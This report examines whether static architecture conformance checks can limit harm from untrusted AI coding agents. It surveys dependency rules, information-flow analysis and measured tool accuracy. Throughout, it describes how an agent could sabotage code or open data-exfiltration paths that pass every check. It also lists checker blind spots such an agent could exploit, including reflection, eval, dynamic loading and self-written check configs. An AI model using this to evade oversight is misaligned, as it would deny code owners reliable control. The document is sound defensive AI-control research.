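# Static architecture checks as a safeguard against untrusted AI coding agents

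## What architecture checks are, and what makes a coding agent untrusted

An architecture conformance check is a program that compares the dependencies in a body of code with the dependencies its designers meant to allow. If the designers decided that an application's screens must not access the database directly, the check reports any screen that does. Software teams have run such checks since the 1990s, mainly to keep large systems in order. The question here is whether the same checks can also limit the harm from an untrusted AI coding agent. A coding agent is an AI system that plans a programming task, edits files, runs tools and proposes or merges changes. It is untrusted when nobody can be sure that it means well. Such an agent might plant a defect in a large codebase or open a route for private data to leave it.

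The question has become practical because agents now write a large share of new code while people read less of it. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, cite an estimate that 22% to 29% of active GitHub projects showed traces of agent use by early 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports traceable AI use in 17% of the pull requests (proposed changes that need approval before joining the main codebase) it studied by the end of the study period, and treats that figure as a minimum. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the requests with no detected AI use. For contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the most heavily automated group, the rate fell below 30%, though it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools arrived.

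*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer had ordered a doubling of merged pull requests per engineer. The share of requests that the firm labeled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90%. The number of requests per reviewer roughly doubled, automated review came to cover more requests than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved requests without comment. Reverts and later fixes stayed flat, which suggests that ordinary quality held up but is weaker evidence against sabotage, because developers don't revert or fix defects they haven't noticed.

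OpenAI has gone further. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product of about a million lines, all written by the company's coding agent, Codex, over five months and roughly 1,500 pull requests. Human review is optional, and the agents often merge their own work. Lopopolo's team built the product around strict layers and used automatic checks to enforce them. In a repository run this way, automatic checks and other agents do much of the reviewing that people used to do, so it matters a good deal what the checks can catch.

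### Modules, dependencies and layers

A module is any named part of a program, such as a file, class, folder or package. Module A depends on module B if the text of A refers explicitly to something in B, for instance by calling one of its functions. Sangal, Jordan and colleagues (2005) use this standard definition in *Using Dependency Models to Manage Complex Software Architecture*. They add that it works well for judging which parts a change might affect, but less well for run-time questions, such as how a failure spreads, which need deeper analysis.

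A dependency rule restricts which parts of a system may use another part or an outside library. Ghimire and Damian give examples of the kind developers write for agents: client code must never import server code, and only the database folder may import the library that accesses the database. A layering constraint is a set of such rules that orders the parts and fixes the direction in which they may depend on each other. Sangal and colleagues define a layered system as one in which each layer may use any layer beneath it, and a strictly layered system as one in which each layer may use only the layer immediately beneath it. Each business area in Lopopolo's product has six layers, in the order data types, configuration, storage access, services, runtime and user interface, with a single permitted entry point for shared concerns such as authentication.

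These rules describe the intended architecture. The built architecture consists of the dependencies actually in the code, and the two tend to diverge as a system ages. *Warnings* (Li, Liang and Avgeriou, 2023) distinguishes two ways this happens. Erosion comes from direct violations of the intended design. Drift comes from extensive changes that violate nothing but introduce design decisions the intended architecture never included. Conformance checks target erosion and detect little drift, because the new decisions break no rule.

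A coding agent starts each session with no memory of the project, so developers write down what it should know in a context file. This is a text file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent loads at the start. Developers can now describe the intended architecture there too, and a few context files contain dependency rules. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 statements about file and folder locations from 3,602 context files, but only 184 dependency rules. The agent may not follow these rules, so someone has to turn them into checks to find out whether it did.

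### Three families of check

Conformance checks are a form of static analysis, which examines a program without running it. *Architectural Conformance Checking for MAPE-K-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (San Martín, de Camargo and Angulo, 2024) breaks the process into stages: state the planned architecture, recover the current one by mapping pieces of code to the planned parts, and compare the two. The classic techniques fall into three families, which differ mostly in how people state the plan.

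The best-known architecture check is the reflexion model. In *Software Reflexion Models* (1995), Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan had an engineer sketch the parts of a system and the connections expected between them, then write a map from source files to parts. A tool extracts the real connections from the code and uses the map to translate them into connections between parts. Connections in both the sketch and the code are called convergences, and those only in the sketch are absences. Those only in the code are divergences, and a check on forbidden dependencies searches for these.

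Murphy and colleagues tried this on the memory-management part of NetBSD, a Unix operating system with about 250,000 lines of C. The tool extracted more than 15,000 calls, and a seven-line map was enough to sort them. One divergence ran from the file system to the pager, which moves memory to and from disk. The developer concluded that optimizations in the file system relied on information from the pager, so a divergence may be deliberate rather than a mistake. Engineers could leave any part of the system they did not care about out of the map, and the comparison does not include code outside it.

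Code query languages treat the program as a database. A tool loads facts about classes, calls and inheritance into tables. An architect then writes each rule as a query that returns the violations, such as every class outside the display package that depends on the graphics library. Queries can express conditions that simpler rule languages cannot, for instance that a class must implement a certain interface. But a collection of queries doesn't show the overall design.

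A dependency structure matrix is a square table with the same modules along both sides. In the version that Sangal and colleagues describe, a mark in column *i* and row *j* means that module *i* depends on module *j*. If the modules are listed from the top layer to the bottom one, a properly layered system has all its marks below the diagonal, and any mark above it shows a lower layer depending on a higher one. Architects then add rules of the form "A can-use B" or "A cannot-use B", which the tool applies in order, so a later rule can make an exception to an earlier one.

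ArchUnit is a free Java library for checking architecture rules; its developers released version 1.4.2 in April 2026. It reads Java bytecode, the compiled form of the program, and developers write their rules as ordinary unit tests. One rule in its user guide forbids classes in any "service" package from accessing classes in any "controller" package. If a service class does so, the test fails and reports the rule, the calling method, the method it called and the line number.

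An architecture checker can miss a violation, meaning it fails to report a forbidden dependency, or raise a false alarm, meaning it reports code that does not break the rule as its author meant it. The rates of both errors have to be measured, but they depend partly on choices people make. In *On the Benefit of Automated Static Analysis*, Gleirscher, Golubitskiy and colleagues (2016) applied reflexion models to the systems of small and medium-sized software firms. They excluded code that did not belong to the system, such as external libraries, and reviewed every reported violation with the firm to remove the ones it tolerated. Both steps make sense when the aim is maintainable code, but someone worried about stolen data would want to know which modules use outside libraries and have a say in which violations are tolerated.

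### Where a check runs

The same rule can run at several points between writing code and merging it into the main codebase, and where it runs determines whether it merely reports a problem or stops it. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (Mamatin and Salov, 2026) defines detection as reporting an inconsistency once it exists, and prevention as blocking or repairing the change before it persists. The paper's prototype runs inside a code editor and detects inconsistencies between a written description of a deployment and the running system, but does not prevent them. Checks in an editor generally have the same limit, because the person typing can ignore the warning.

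A check can also run inside the agent's feedback loop. The agent makes a change, a hook runs the check, and the agent reads the result and tries again. In *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a hook that runs ArchUnit tests for violations of module boundaries. Lopopolo's team wrote the error messages of its custom checks to put repair instructions into the agent's context. Running checks in this loop is fast and takes little compute, and the loop is probably the most useful place for a check when the agent is trying to comply.

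The last place is the merge gate, an automatic check that must pass before a change enters the main codebase. Böckeler recommends repeating the fast checks in the shared pipeline even when the agent has already run them. The repetition is a useful backup for quality, but it matters more for security, because a check on the agent's own machine depends on the agent to run it and act on the result. A gate doesn't need the agent's cooperation, provided the agent cannot edit the rules, the checker or the settings that make the gate compulsory. As described, Lopopolo's repository does not meet that condition, because Codex also wrote the custom checks and the pipeline configuration. The team also deliberately keeps blocking gates to a minimum because it considers waiting a greater burden than correcting mistakes.

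### Careless agents and untrusted agents

Most of what people know about agents and architecture concerns carelessness. *ContextCov* (2026) gives a typical example from VS Code, a widely used code editor with a layered design. An agent focused on adding a small function for tidying file paths might put it in the workbench layer because the code that will call it is there, even though the layering rules require it to go elsewhere. Lopopolo reports that Codex also copies patterns already in the repository, including poor ones, which causes the design to drift.

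A coding agent is untrusted when the people defending a system do not assume that it has good intentions. Its training may have given it aims its developers did not want, someone may have put hostile instructions in a document or web page it reads, or a compromised tool may be feeding it false information. An untrusted agent may still work honestly, and it may also be careless, but the defenders do not assume that its errors are accidents.

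Three further terms follow from this:

- **Sabotage** is a deliberate change that makes software fail, weakens its security or gives someone hidden access.
- An **exfiltration path** is a route in code by which protected data can leave the system. An honest mistake can create one as well as sabotage can.
- **AI control** is the collective name for safety measures meant to hold even if the AI system is trying to cause harm. Monitoring, independent review and isolation are the usual ones.

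A check's error rate is a better guide to how it will perform against a careless agent than against an untrusted one. Suppose a checker reports nine out of ten forbidden dependencies. If a careless agent's mistakes are spread evenly across the different kinds of dependency, the check will catch about nine in ten of them, and a second mistake gives the check another chance to catch the agent. An untrusted agent may take the rule into account when choosing its changes. If it knows which kinds of dependency the checker overlooks, the nine-in-ten rate no longer predicts how many of its violations will be caught. It may not even need a forbidden dependency, since harmful code can comply with all the rules.

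A precise error message that helps a well-meaning agent fix its work also shows a malicious agent what the check will and won't catch. Böckeler asks whether a check that never fires is a sign of high quality or of inadequate detection. An untrusted agent may also have learned to evade the check, and the record of passed checks looks the same in all three cases.

### Tools built against decay

The makers of these tools had problems other than untrusted agents in mind. Murphy and colleagues wanted to help engineers understand unfamiliar code, and wrote that their approach was "not intended to specify or enforce a desired structure". Sangal and colleagues wanted enforcement, but against deviations that developers usually introduce "unwittingly". San Martín and colleagues attributed departures from the plan to accident or pragmatic trade-offs. ArchUnit's *Why test your architecture?* promises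 better code and no decline in development speed. The recent work with agents has the same purpose. In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026) observed that all the measures in OpenAI's account aim at internal quality and maintainability, and that verification of what the software does is missing. She also noted that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code.

It is still reasonable to borrow these tools for security. A rule that only the database folder may import the database library can be written the same way whether the goal is to keep code tidy or to prevent theft. Sangal and colleagues already applied their rules to external libraries to stop the use of those libraries from spreading. A team could use the same form of rule to confine network access or customer records to a few small modules, then focus its limited human attention on changes to those modules.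 This would be useful even if the check alone stopped no determined attacker, but only if the rule covers the right operations and the tool detects most of the ways code can reach them.

Almost no published study tests an architecture check against an untrusted agent, so the evidence has to come from neighboring fields. Theory can establish what a dependency rule would guarantee if the tool were perfect, and benchmarks measure how far real tools fall short of that. Experiments with coding agents show how often agents break architectural rules when nobody has asked them to do harm. Studies of public repositories show whether teams keep their code and rules consistent and who can change the rules. Evidence on hostile intent comes from tests of static analysis on malicious software packages, measurements of the privileged operations that packages can reach, and incident reports on supply-chain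 attacks, in which someone slips harmful code into software that others install. This evidence is mostly about human attackers, and it is uncertain how well it applies to an AI agent working inside the codebase.

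## What a dependency rule can and cannot prove

Even if a conformance checker makes no mistakes and the agent can change neither the checker nor its rules, a passed check guarantees only what the checker compares. That comparison has changed little since the 1990s. *Discovering the Relation Between Architectural Models and Reference Architectures* (2026) describes much the same procedure as Murphy and colleagues did in 1995. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to code from language models, comparing the code's dependency graph with constraints that people declared in advance.

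### From source code to a list of violations

The tool first extracts dependencies as pairs, such as a function and a function it calls. Someone has to choose which relations count as dependencies. Murphy and colleagues report that the engineers who used reflexion models on NetBSD and Microsoft Excel both started with calls. Both later added references to global data, meaning variables that many parts of a program can share. A call graph alone does not show that two functions use the same variable.

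Next the tool assigns each end of a pair to a module using the engineer's map, which is usually a set of patterns that match file and folder names. The NetBSD map needed only seven lines, but the one for Excel's 1.2 million lines of code had almost 1,000 entries because the engineer wanted enough detail to plan a restructuring. The 1995 tools could list the code that a map left out, and anyone who relies on a clean result should look at that list first. The map also classifies code only by name and location, so a file in the service folder counts as service code whatever it does.

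The last step compares the connections in the plan, *P*, with those found in the code, *C*. The convergences are *P* ∩ *C* (in both), the divergences are *C* \ *P* (only in the code), and the absences are *P* \ *C* (only in the plan). In NetBSD, there was a corresponding absence for the divergence from the file system to the pager, because the developer had expected calls in the opposite direction and the tool found none.

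A single pair creates a connection. The tool prints the number of pairs behind each connection, but one based on sixty calls is still a convergence after someone deletes fifty-nine of them. If the plan has the service module calling an authentication module, the comparison shows an absence only when the last such call is gone. A check for forbidden dependencies alone would not report the absence even then.

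### Four modules and three permitted connections

An online shop might have four modules. The interface shows pages to customers, the service module processes orders, the data module stores customer records, and the network module contacts outside companies such as couriers and banks. Each module could depend on any of the other three, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible directed connections. The design allows three: interface to service, service to data, and service to network.

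| From ↓ to → | Interface | Service | Data | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Interface** | – | allowed | forbidden, but reachable through service | forbidden, but reachable through service |
| **Service** | forbidden | – | allowed | allowed |
| **Data** | forbidden | forbidden | – | forbidden |
| **Network** | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | – |

Suppose an agent moves the courier booking from the service module into the order page, so that interface code now imports the network module and the service no longer does. The code then connects interface to service, service to data, and interface to network. The first two connections are convergences, and the third is a divergence. The missing connection from service to network is an absence. The other eight possible connections are neither expected nor present. A merge gate that enforces the rule stops this change, and its error message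 can include the line responsible.

Now suppose the agent leaves the booking where it was and edits the service module to send the courier each customer's card number along with the address. The service module already reads from the data module and calls the network module, so the graph keeps the same three connections, all of them convergences, and the check passes. It would also pass if the agent made the service module miscalculate refunds. Neither change violates the dependency rule, so a better extractor would not catch either.

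The interface can also still reach the network indirectly. It may call the service module, which may call the network module, so an interface function can cause a message to leave the system without referring to the code that sends it. Some tools can check for such chains. *Contract types*, in the documentation for the Python rule checker Import Linter, describes a "forbidden" rule that covers both direct and indirect imports. In the shop, such a rule between interface and network would fail on ordinary code, because the permitted design contains that chain. The team would have to turn on an option that allows indirect imports or use a "protected" rule, which lets only listed modules import the network module directly. Either choice would limit the check to direct references.

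Checking chains is more useful where no legitimate chain exists, as with seven of the nine forbidden connections in the table, including the one from data to network. If the team enforces all nine direct prohibitions, no chain among the four modules can create those seven connections. A chain could still run through a fifth module that the rules do not mention, such as a folder of shared utilities, but an indirect check would find it.

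Dependencies do not reliably show where data goes. The service module calls the data module and so depends on it, but the data module returns customer records to the service module, which can then pass them to the network module. Records can therefore travel from data to network even though no chain of dependencies runs in that direction. Because a call can carry information to the called function and back, the three permitted connections let information pass from any of the four modules to any other.

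### What the rule does for reviewers

If the extractor finds every reference and the map covers every file, a passed check proves that no code in the interface or data modules refers directly to the network module. Suppose the shop has 1,000 files, of which 40 belong to the service and network modules. A reviewer worried about code that contacts outside companies can concentrate on those 40, because the check has ruled out direct references to the network module in the other 960, even if nobody reads them.

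How much the rule protects depends on two conditions. It has to cover every way of opening a connection, including outside libraries as well as the shop's own network module. Import Linter can forbid external packages, but according to an older version of its documentation, such rules can only apply to a whole package, so a team that needs one harmless part of a library has to allow the rest too. The service module must also offer the interface only narrow functions, which the rule can't check because the dependency graph is the same either way. If the module offers a function that sends any text to any address, interface code can use the network almost as freely as before, and reviewers have to read every call to that function. If it offers only a function that books a courier for a given order number, the interface can choose only the order number.

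### Why no tool can settle every question about behavior

A tool that checked what the service module does would be better, but a result by the mathematician H. G. Rice limits all such tools. A property of behavior is nontrivial if some programs have it and others lack it, such as "never sends a card number to the courier" or "always pays the correct refund". In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) considered programs that list sets of whole numbers. He proved that no general method can take any such program and decide whether the set it lists has a given nontrivial property. He added that considering only programs that finish on every input does not help.

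No tool can report every program that leaks data and also pass every program that does not. Denning and Denning (1977) gave a short argument for this in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*. Any program *f* can be extended with a forbidden transfer of data that happens only if *f* finishes. A tool that could always decide whether the extended program leaks could therefore decide whether *f* finishes. This is the halting problem, which mathematicians have known since the 1930s has no general solution.

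Rice's theorem concerns a single method that must work for every program. Rice noted that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", and it may be feasible to prove that one service module never sends card numbers. Unlike analysts who study other people's programs, the owners of a codebase can also use a merge gate to reject code that their tool cannot analyze, so that the agent has to write something simpler.

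Rice's result does not apply to a dependency rule, because the rule concerns a program's text rather than its behavior. A checker can determine whether a file contains a certain import statement by reading the file. But the import may sit in code that never runs, so the checker reports a connection that is never used. A program may also make a connection while it runs that its text does not state plainly. Krahn and Rumpe (2014), in *Towards Enabling Architectural Refactorings through Source Code Annotations*, name two language features that prevent a full static analysis of dependencies in arbitrary programs: late binding, where the program chooses which version of a function to call as it runs, and reflection, where it can look up its own parts by name. They add that connections between components may exist only as entries in a table or as settings that the program reads when it starts.

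### Soundness, precision and "soundiness"

No tool can be right about every program, so its makers have to decide which errors to accept. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto on static analysis, defines an analysis as sound if its result covers everything the program could do in any run, and as precise to the extent that it leaves out things the program could never do. For an architecture checker, unsoundness means missed violations and imprecision means false alarms. Smaragdakis (2016) explained in a conference talk that people who study programs by running them typically use "sound" in close to the opposite sense, for a tool that reports only real bugs.

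The manifesto's central claim is that practical tools are unsound on purpose. Every realistic whole-program analysis tool known to its authors deliberately left something out. Most such tools have a sound core. For instance, they consider both branches when a program can take either. But for a few difficult features, they assume that some possible behavior cannot happen. A JavaScript tool may treat `eval`, which runs a piece of text as code, as if it did nothing, unless the tool can work out the text in advance. Java tools commonly make similar assumptions about reflection, code that the program loads while running, and code written in other languages. The manifesto calls such an analysis "soundy".

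The shop example shows why toolmakers do this. Suppose one line in the interface module picks a component by a name that the program computes while running. A sound checker has to allow for every name, so it adds connections from interface to service, data and network, two of which the rules forbid. If the line only ever picks a page layout, both reports are false alarms. With hundreds of such lines, the graph would contain nearly every connection, and the team would switch the checker off. A soundy checker adds no connection for the line, which is correct if the line only picks a page layout but wrong if it ever picks the network module. Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark in which ten tools reported 77% of the dependencies on average.

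The manifesto lists security analysis among the uses that can tolerate unsoundness. That is reasonable when the aim is to find accidental weaknesses, since each one found is a gain and nobody deliberately hid the rest. It is much less convincing for a merge gate meant to stop an untrusted agent. According to the manifesto, experts know well which language features the tools leave out, and a capable agent may know them too. These features are not rare. Very few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval` entirely, and an analysis of the Eclipse programming environment that ignored reflection would probably miss most of the program.

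The manifesto calls on researchers to state which features their analyses handle unsoundly and to measure how much this matters in the programs they analyze. This would still help defenders, because a team with such a list can count how many of its files use those features and forbid them where it can do without them. A check can again tell from the text alone whether a file uses `eval` under its ordinary name. Smaragdakis observed that an analysis that is sound for a restricted language is typically not sound for the full one, which suggests that restricting the language is one way to regain some soundness. Such restrictions are inconvenient, because many programmers and libraries rely on those features.

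### The confinement problem

Neither the dependency rule nor the analyses described so far show what a module does with data it is allowed to read. Computer scientists have worked on this question since the early 1970s. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who has to give private data to a service written by someone else. Even if the service can read nothing else, it can harm the customer by working incorrectly or by passing the data to the service's owner. Incorrect work leaves evidence in the results, but a leak generally leaves none. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

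The simplest solution is total isolation, where the confined program calls no other program. Lampson dismissed this as impractical, since even reading a file requires help from the operating system. A weaker rule is that any program the confined one calls must be either trusted or confined. This resembles a check on indirect imports but is stricter, because a design can permit calls to a module that is neither trusted nor confined. In the shop, the service module is allowed to call the network module, so confining the service would require either confining the network module too or trusting it not to pass on what it receives.

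Lampson sorted the routes by which data can escape into three kinds:

- **Storage channels** are places, such as files, that the confined program can write and another program can read.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, which the owner must see and which could carry hidden information.
- **Covert channels** are effects that nobody designed to carry information, such as the load a program puts on the computer.

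A dependency rule does little to block any of these channels. Two modules can share a file or a database table without referring to each other. The rule expressly allows the service module's messages to the courier, which are a legitimate channel, and covert channels don't appear in an import graph. For a coding agent inside an ordinary company's codebase, the legitimate channels are probably the most important, because an agent that can edit a module that is allowed to contact the outside world has little need for a subtler one.

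Lampson thought that a fixed format could cut what a bill might carry to a few bits or tens of bits, and that reducing it to zero would take far stronger measures. Where sealing the covert channels was too expensive, he suggested limiting how much they could carry. Two years later Steven Lipner concluded, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert ones carries an unreasonable performance penalty.

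In this sense, a system confines a program while it runs, and Lampson stressed that confinement is not a property of the program itself. Tools that enforce permissions at runtime work the same way. A static check has to establish from the source code, before the program runs, that the program will stay within its limits.

### Following the data instead of the dependencies

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) describes how a static check might track where information goes. Denning observed that most access controls govern who may read or write an object directly, but ignore the paths along which information can then travel. Dependency rules ignore those paths too. Denning's model assigns a security class to every object that holds information, down to single variables, and specifies which classes may flow into which others. In this model, a system is secure if no sequence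 of operations can cause a forbidden flow.

The most important condition on permitted flows here is transitivity. If a policy lets information flow from class A to class B, and from B to class C, it must also let it flow from A to C, because a program could copy the information through B in two steps. The shop's dependency rules let the interface depend on the service and the service depend on the network, but they don't let the interface depend on the network. These rules are sensible for controlling where code may appear, but they would be inconsistent as rules about information, so a team cannot simply reinterpret its dependency rules as a policy on data.

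A policy for the shop could use sets of properties as classes, as Denning does for a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Information may flow from one object to another only if the receiving object has all the properties of the sending object. Customers' addresses and the connection to the courier would have the class {address}, and card numbers and the connection to the bank would have the class {payment}. When a program combines two pieces of information, the result takes the properties of both, so a message that contains an address and a card number would have the class {address, payment} and could not go to the courier. The check would reject the edit that the dependency rule let through, even though the edit added no dependency.

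The analysis must also track information that reaches a variable without being copied there. In an example from Denning and Denning, *x* is either 0 or 1, and a program sets *y* to 1, then resets it to 0 if *x* equals 0. *y* then always equals *x*, although the program never assigned one to the other. If *x* recorded whether a customer was in debt and *y* went to the courier, the courier would learn whether the customer was in debt. To catch this implicit flow, the analysis requires that information in a condition be allowed to flow to every variable the program can change as a result of that condition.

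The authors built these requirements into a procedure that a compiler could carry out as it read the program. The procedure only has to check each direct step, because permitted flows are transitive. They proved that every program it certifies is secure, under certain assumptions about the program's declarations and how it runs. This is a much stronger guarantee than a dependency rule can offer. Denning saw an advantage in checking the program before it runs, because a program checked during the run could reveal a secret through the pattern of violations in a log.

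The procedure gets around the undecidability result by rejecting some safe programs. It rejects any program whose text specifies a forbidden flow, even if no run could cause that flow. Denning and Denning's example contains a forbidden assignment that runs only if *x* is both equal to 0 and not equal to 0. The procedure rejects this program, although the assignment can never run. Real examples are less contrived, and each one leaves a developer to rewrite harmless code or argue for an exception.

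Denning's approach also needs more declarations than a dependency rule does. A dependency rule needs a map from files to modules and a short list of permitted connections. Gleirscher, Golubitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Introduction of Static Quality Analysis in Small and Medium-Sized Software Enterprises*, tried conformance checks and two other kinds of static analysis on five systems of roughly 100,000 to 560,000 lines, and found that introducing a technique mostly took less than one person-hour. Denning's approach requires a security class for every object the program uses, and those classes have to be right. If the agent that writes the code also chooses the classes, it can label a card number as harmless and the analysis will accept the label. Krahn and Rumpe had a related problem with notes in source code that assign each programming class to an architectural component. A tool could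 compare the notes with the plan automatically, but a person still had to check that the notes matched the code.

Shared libraries are harder still. A general sorting procedure, for example, should accept data of any class. In the basic scheme, its author has to declare its inputs as the highest class, which puts its outputs in that class too, so even a sorted list of public product names is classed as confidential. Denning and Denning considered preparing a separate version for every combination of classes but doubted that this was workable when there were many. They preferred to restrict such procedures so that their results depend only on their inputs and public information, and so that they write nothing outside themselves except those results. Every procedure that a certified program calls also needs certification. For a modern application that depends on hundreds of outside packages,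 this requirement alone would probably rule out complete coverage, though a team might achieve it for a small module that handles card numbers.

Even then, the procedure relies on run-time checks, for example to make sure that a program does not write past the end of a list, and it does not cover running time, power use or other covert channels. It also checks only where information goes. Denning wrote that a practical system needs access controls as well as flow controls, but neither kind shows that the program works correctly. A service module that pays the wrong refund can comply with every dependency rule and every flow policy. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for a program that fails to perform as advertised, short of certifying the program itself.

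## How accurately the tools find dependencies

A passed check rules out forbidden references only if the checker finds every reference, and real checkers miss some. The 77% average that Ghimire and Damian cite comes from *The accuracy of dependency analysis in static architecture compliance checking* by Pruijt, Köppe and colleagues (2016; in print 2017). They tested ten architecture checkers on Java code they had written for the benchmark.

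### Ten tools on the same Java code

The test code contains 34 types of dependency. In 25, one class refers to another directly, and in the other nine it does so through a third class. The direct dependencies are calls, uses of another class's variables, inheritance, declarations of a type, annotations (labels attached to code) and imports.

*Accuracy Test of Software Architecture Compliance Checking Tools* (Pruijt, Köppe and colleagues, 2015) is a manual for the test procedure. The tester loads the code, defines the modules, forbids certain dependencies between them, and records which dependencies and violations the tool reports. The test has 64 cases with a forbidden dependency, 34 direct and 30 indirect. Another 64 cases use copies of the same classes in packages that no rule restricts, so any violation reported there is a false alarm.

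The test classes were also designed to keep easy dependencies from hiding hard ones. A Java class that calls another class usually also imports it and declares a variable of its type, so a tool that misses the call may still report the import. A shared parent class therefore holds many of the declarations, which leaves little in each test class apart from the dependency being tested.

On average, the tools reported 77% of the dependencies in this code. In a second test, on one module of FreeMind, an open-source program for drawing mind maps, they reported 72%. The ten tools differed widely, and all had room to improve. The paper identifies ten types of dependency that were hard to detect, and counts how often they occur in five open-source systems to show that the gaps matter outside a test.

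The 77% is a share of dependencies, and in ordinary code a class that breaks a rule often creates several, such as an import, a declaration and some calls. A merge gate needs to find only one of them, so a checker with this score would probably catch more than 77% of careless violations. But the benchmark is lenient, because its direct dependency types are everyday Java features and exclude reflection and code in other languages, which static analysis is known to handle badly. The tools missed almost a quarter of the dependencies even without these.

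### Newer tests

These scores are for software from about 2015, so they are a poor guide to the current version of any tool. Pruijt and colleagues published the test code and a scoring form, so a team could run the benchmark on the checker it uses now. The newer tests described here use other code and mostly other tools, so they can't show whether the average has risen.

*RefExpo* (2024) introduces a program that extracts dependencies, and measures its recall, the share of true dependencies that it finds. Recall was 85% on a suite of Java test cases and 68% on a Python suite. It rose to 100% and 97% on cleaned versions of these suites, so the score depends heavily on which cases the testers count. No complete list of true dependencies existed for eight real GitHub projects, so the paper measured how much RefExpo's output overlapped with that of five other tools, including Sonargraph, a commercial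 product that also checks architecture rules. Overlap is weak evidence of accuracy because several tools can miss the same dependency.

*Depends-Kotlin* (2024) covers projects that mix Java with Kotlin, a related language. Its extractor found 85.0% of the dependencies listed by a reference tool from JetBrains, which created Kotlin, and 97.9% of the dependencies the extractor reported were correct. The paper calls this comparison coarse because the reference tool shows only that a dependency exists, not its kind. In a separate manual check, 206 of 213 reported dependencies were correct.

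Dependencies are harder to extract when a system is made of microservices, separate programs that communicate over a network, because import statements may not show those connections. *Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications* (2024) examined nine tools for reconstructing the architecture of such systems. Only six were accurate enough on at least one characteristic to be worth comparing. Among those six, at least one tool or combination of tools scored above 0.90 for recall, and at least one scored above 0.90 for precision, the share of reports that are correct. Combining tools generally helped. A team could also combine architecture checkers, but it would get the false alarms of each one and still miss any dependency that none of them detects.

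### What programs call when they run

Researchers can find dependencies that a tool missed without a complete list of the true ones. They use the tool to build a static call graph, which lists the calls it predicts from the program's code, then run the program and record the calls it makes. If a recorded call is absent from the graph, the tool missed it. A predicted call that never happens isn't necessarily a mistake, because the run may not have reached that part of the program.

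The largest of these comparisons, *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024), ran 13 static tools on 1,000 recent Android apps. It also ran each app for five minutes with random input. On average, the tools' call graphs left out 61% of the methods (functions belonging to a class) that ran, and even in the best case they left out at least 40%. More precise graphs tended to omit more. On average, the tools finished a graph within an hour for only 58% of the apps. A merge gate that relied on this kind of analysis would need a policy for changes that the tool could not finish analyzing.

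A major cause was that Android apps hand much of their control to the Android framework, which later calls app methods that nothing in the app's own code calls. The tools may do better on server software that relies less on such frameworks. The random input reached only 8% of each app's methods on average, and Samhi and colleagues argue that this makes their result a lower bound. That is true of the number of missed methods, but the percentage could be higher or lower if more methods were reached, because the methods that random input reaches may not be typical.

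Results for other languages are not much more reassuring. *DyPyBench* (2024) compared static call graphs with the calls that 39 Python projects made during their own tests, and only 49% of those calls were in the static graphs. The static graphs were much larger than the recorded ones, so a long list of dependencies can still be badly incomplete. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) measured recall in three ways, including one based on the targets of each call and another on the functions that the program can reach, and found that recall varied widely between programs. An earlier evaluation of the same technique used only the call-target measure, and recall was typically above 80%.

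None of these figures is the miss rate of an architecture checker. If a file in the online shop's interface module imports the network module, a checker that reads import statements reports the import even if no tool can trace the calls that follow. Missing calls matter for a dependency rule when no import or other plain reference reveals the connection. They matter much more for an analysis that follows data through a program, because it cannot follow the data through a call it does not know about.

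### The known blind spots

*Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) examines why static call graphs miss calls. The study compared graphs from three widely used Java tools, WALA, OPAL and Soot, with recorded program runs and collected 1,459 calls that the graphs lacked. An AI agent proposed causes for the missing calls, and the system accepted a cause only if three separate tests supported it. It confirmed 151 causes, and a manual audit agreed with all of them. The system then matched another 1,227 calls to these causes, and 86% of the matches in a checked sample were correct.

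This study and the others in this section identify several classes of blind spot, but they measure few of them separately:

- **Reflection**, the lookup of parts by name at run time. Rafieian and colleagues cite an earlier test in which OPAL handled 6 of 16 cases. They found that it can follow a lookup when the name is fixed in the text but not when the name comes from a variable, so "supports reflection" is too vague a description of a tool to rely on.
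- **Dynamic loading**, where a program brings in code while it is running. Ghimire and Damian excluded it from their checker by design, and for this and other reasons treat their counts of broken rules as lower bounds.
- **Native code**, which is compiled for the processor and often written in a different language from the rest of the program. Rafieian and colleagues name it as a common source of missing calls. The 13 Android tools included one built for native code and one built for reflection, but every tool still missed a substantial share of the methods that ran.
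- **Generated code**, which another program writes during the build or the run. Rafieian and colleagues left out calls to some of the code that Java generates for itself, because they could not tie those calls reliably to a place in the application. Their count therefore understates this class.
- **Build files**, which can declare a dependency that no source file mentions. Ghimire and Damian did not count these either.

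Whether something in a build file breaks a rule is partly a matter of definition. When Ghimire and Damian first had two AI labelers judge whether intact rules really held, the two agreed on only 78% of them, mainly because the instructions did not specify whether build files and dynamic loading counted. Agreement rose to 95% once the instructions excluded both. A team that cares about data leaving its system would probably want them included, since a new outside library is a new dependency wherever the project declares it.

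The tools rarely report which code they could not analyze. Rafieian and colleagues report that the documentation gives only overall statistics, and that the tool prints no warning when it cannot analyze something. The user sees the same clean result whether the tool analyzed the whole program or skipped part of it.

### Two audits of checkers for agent rules

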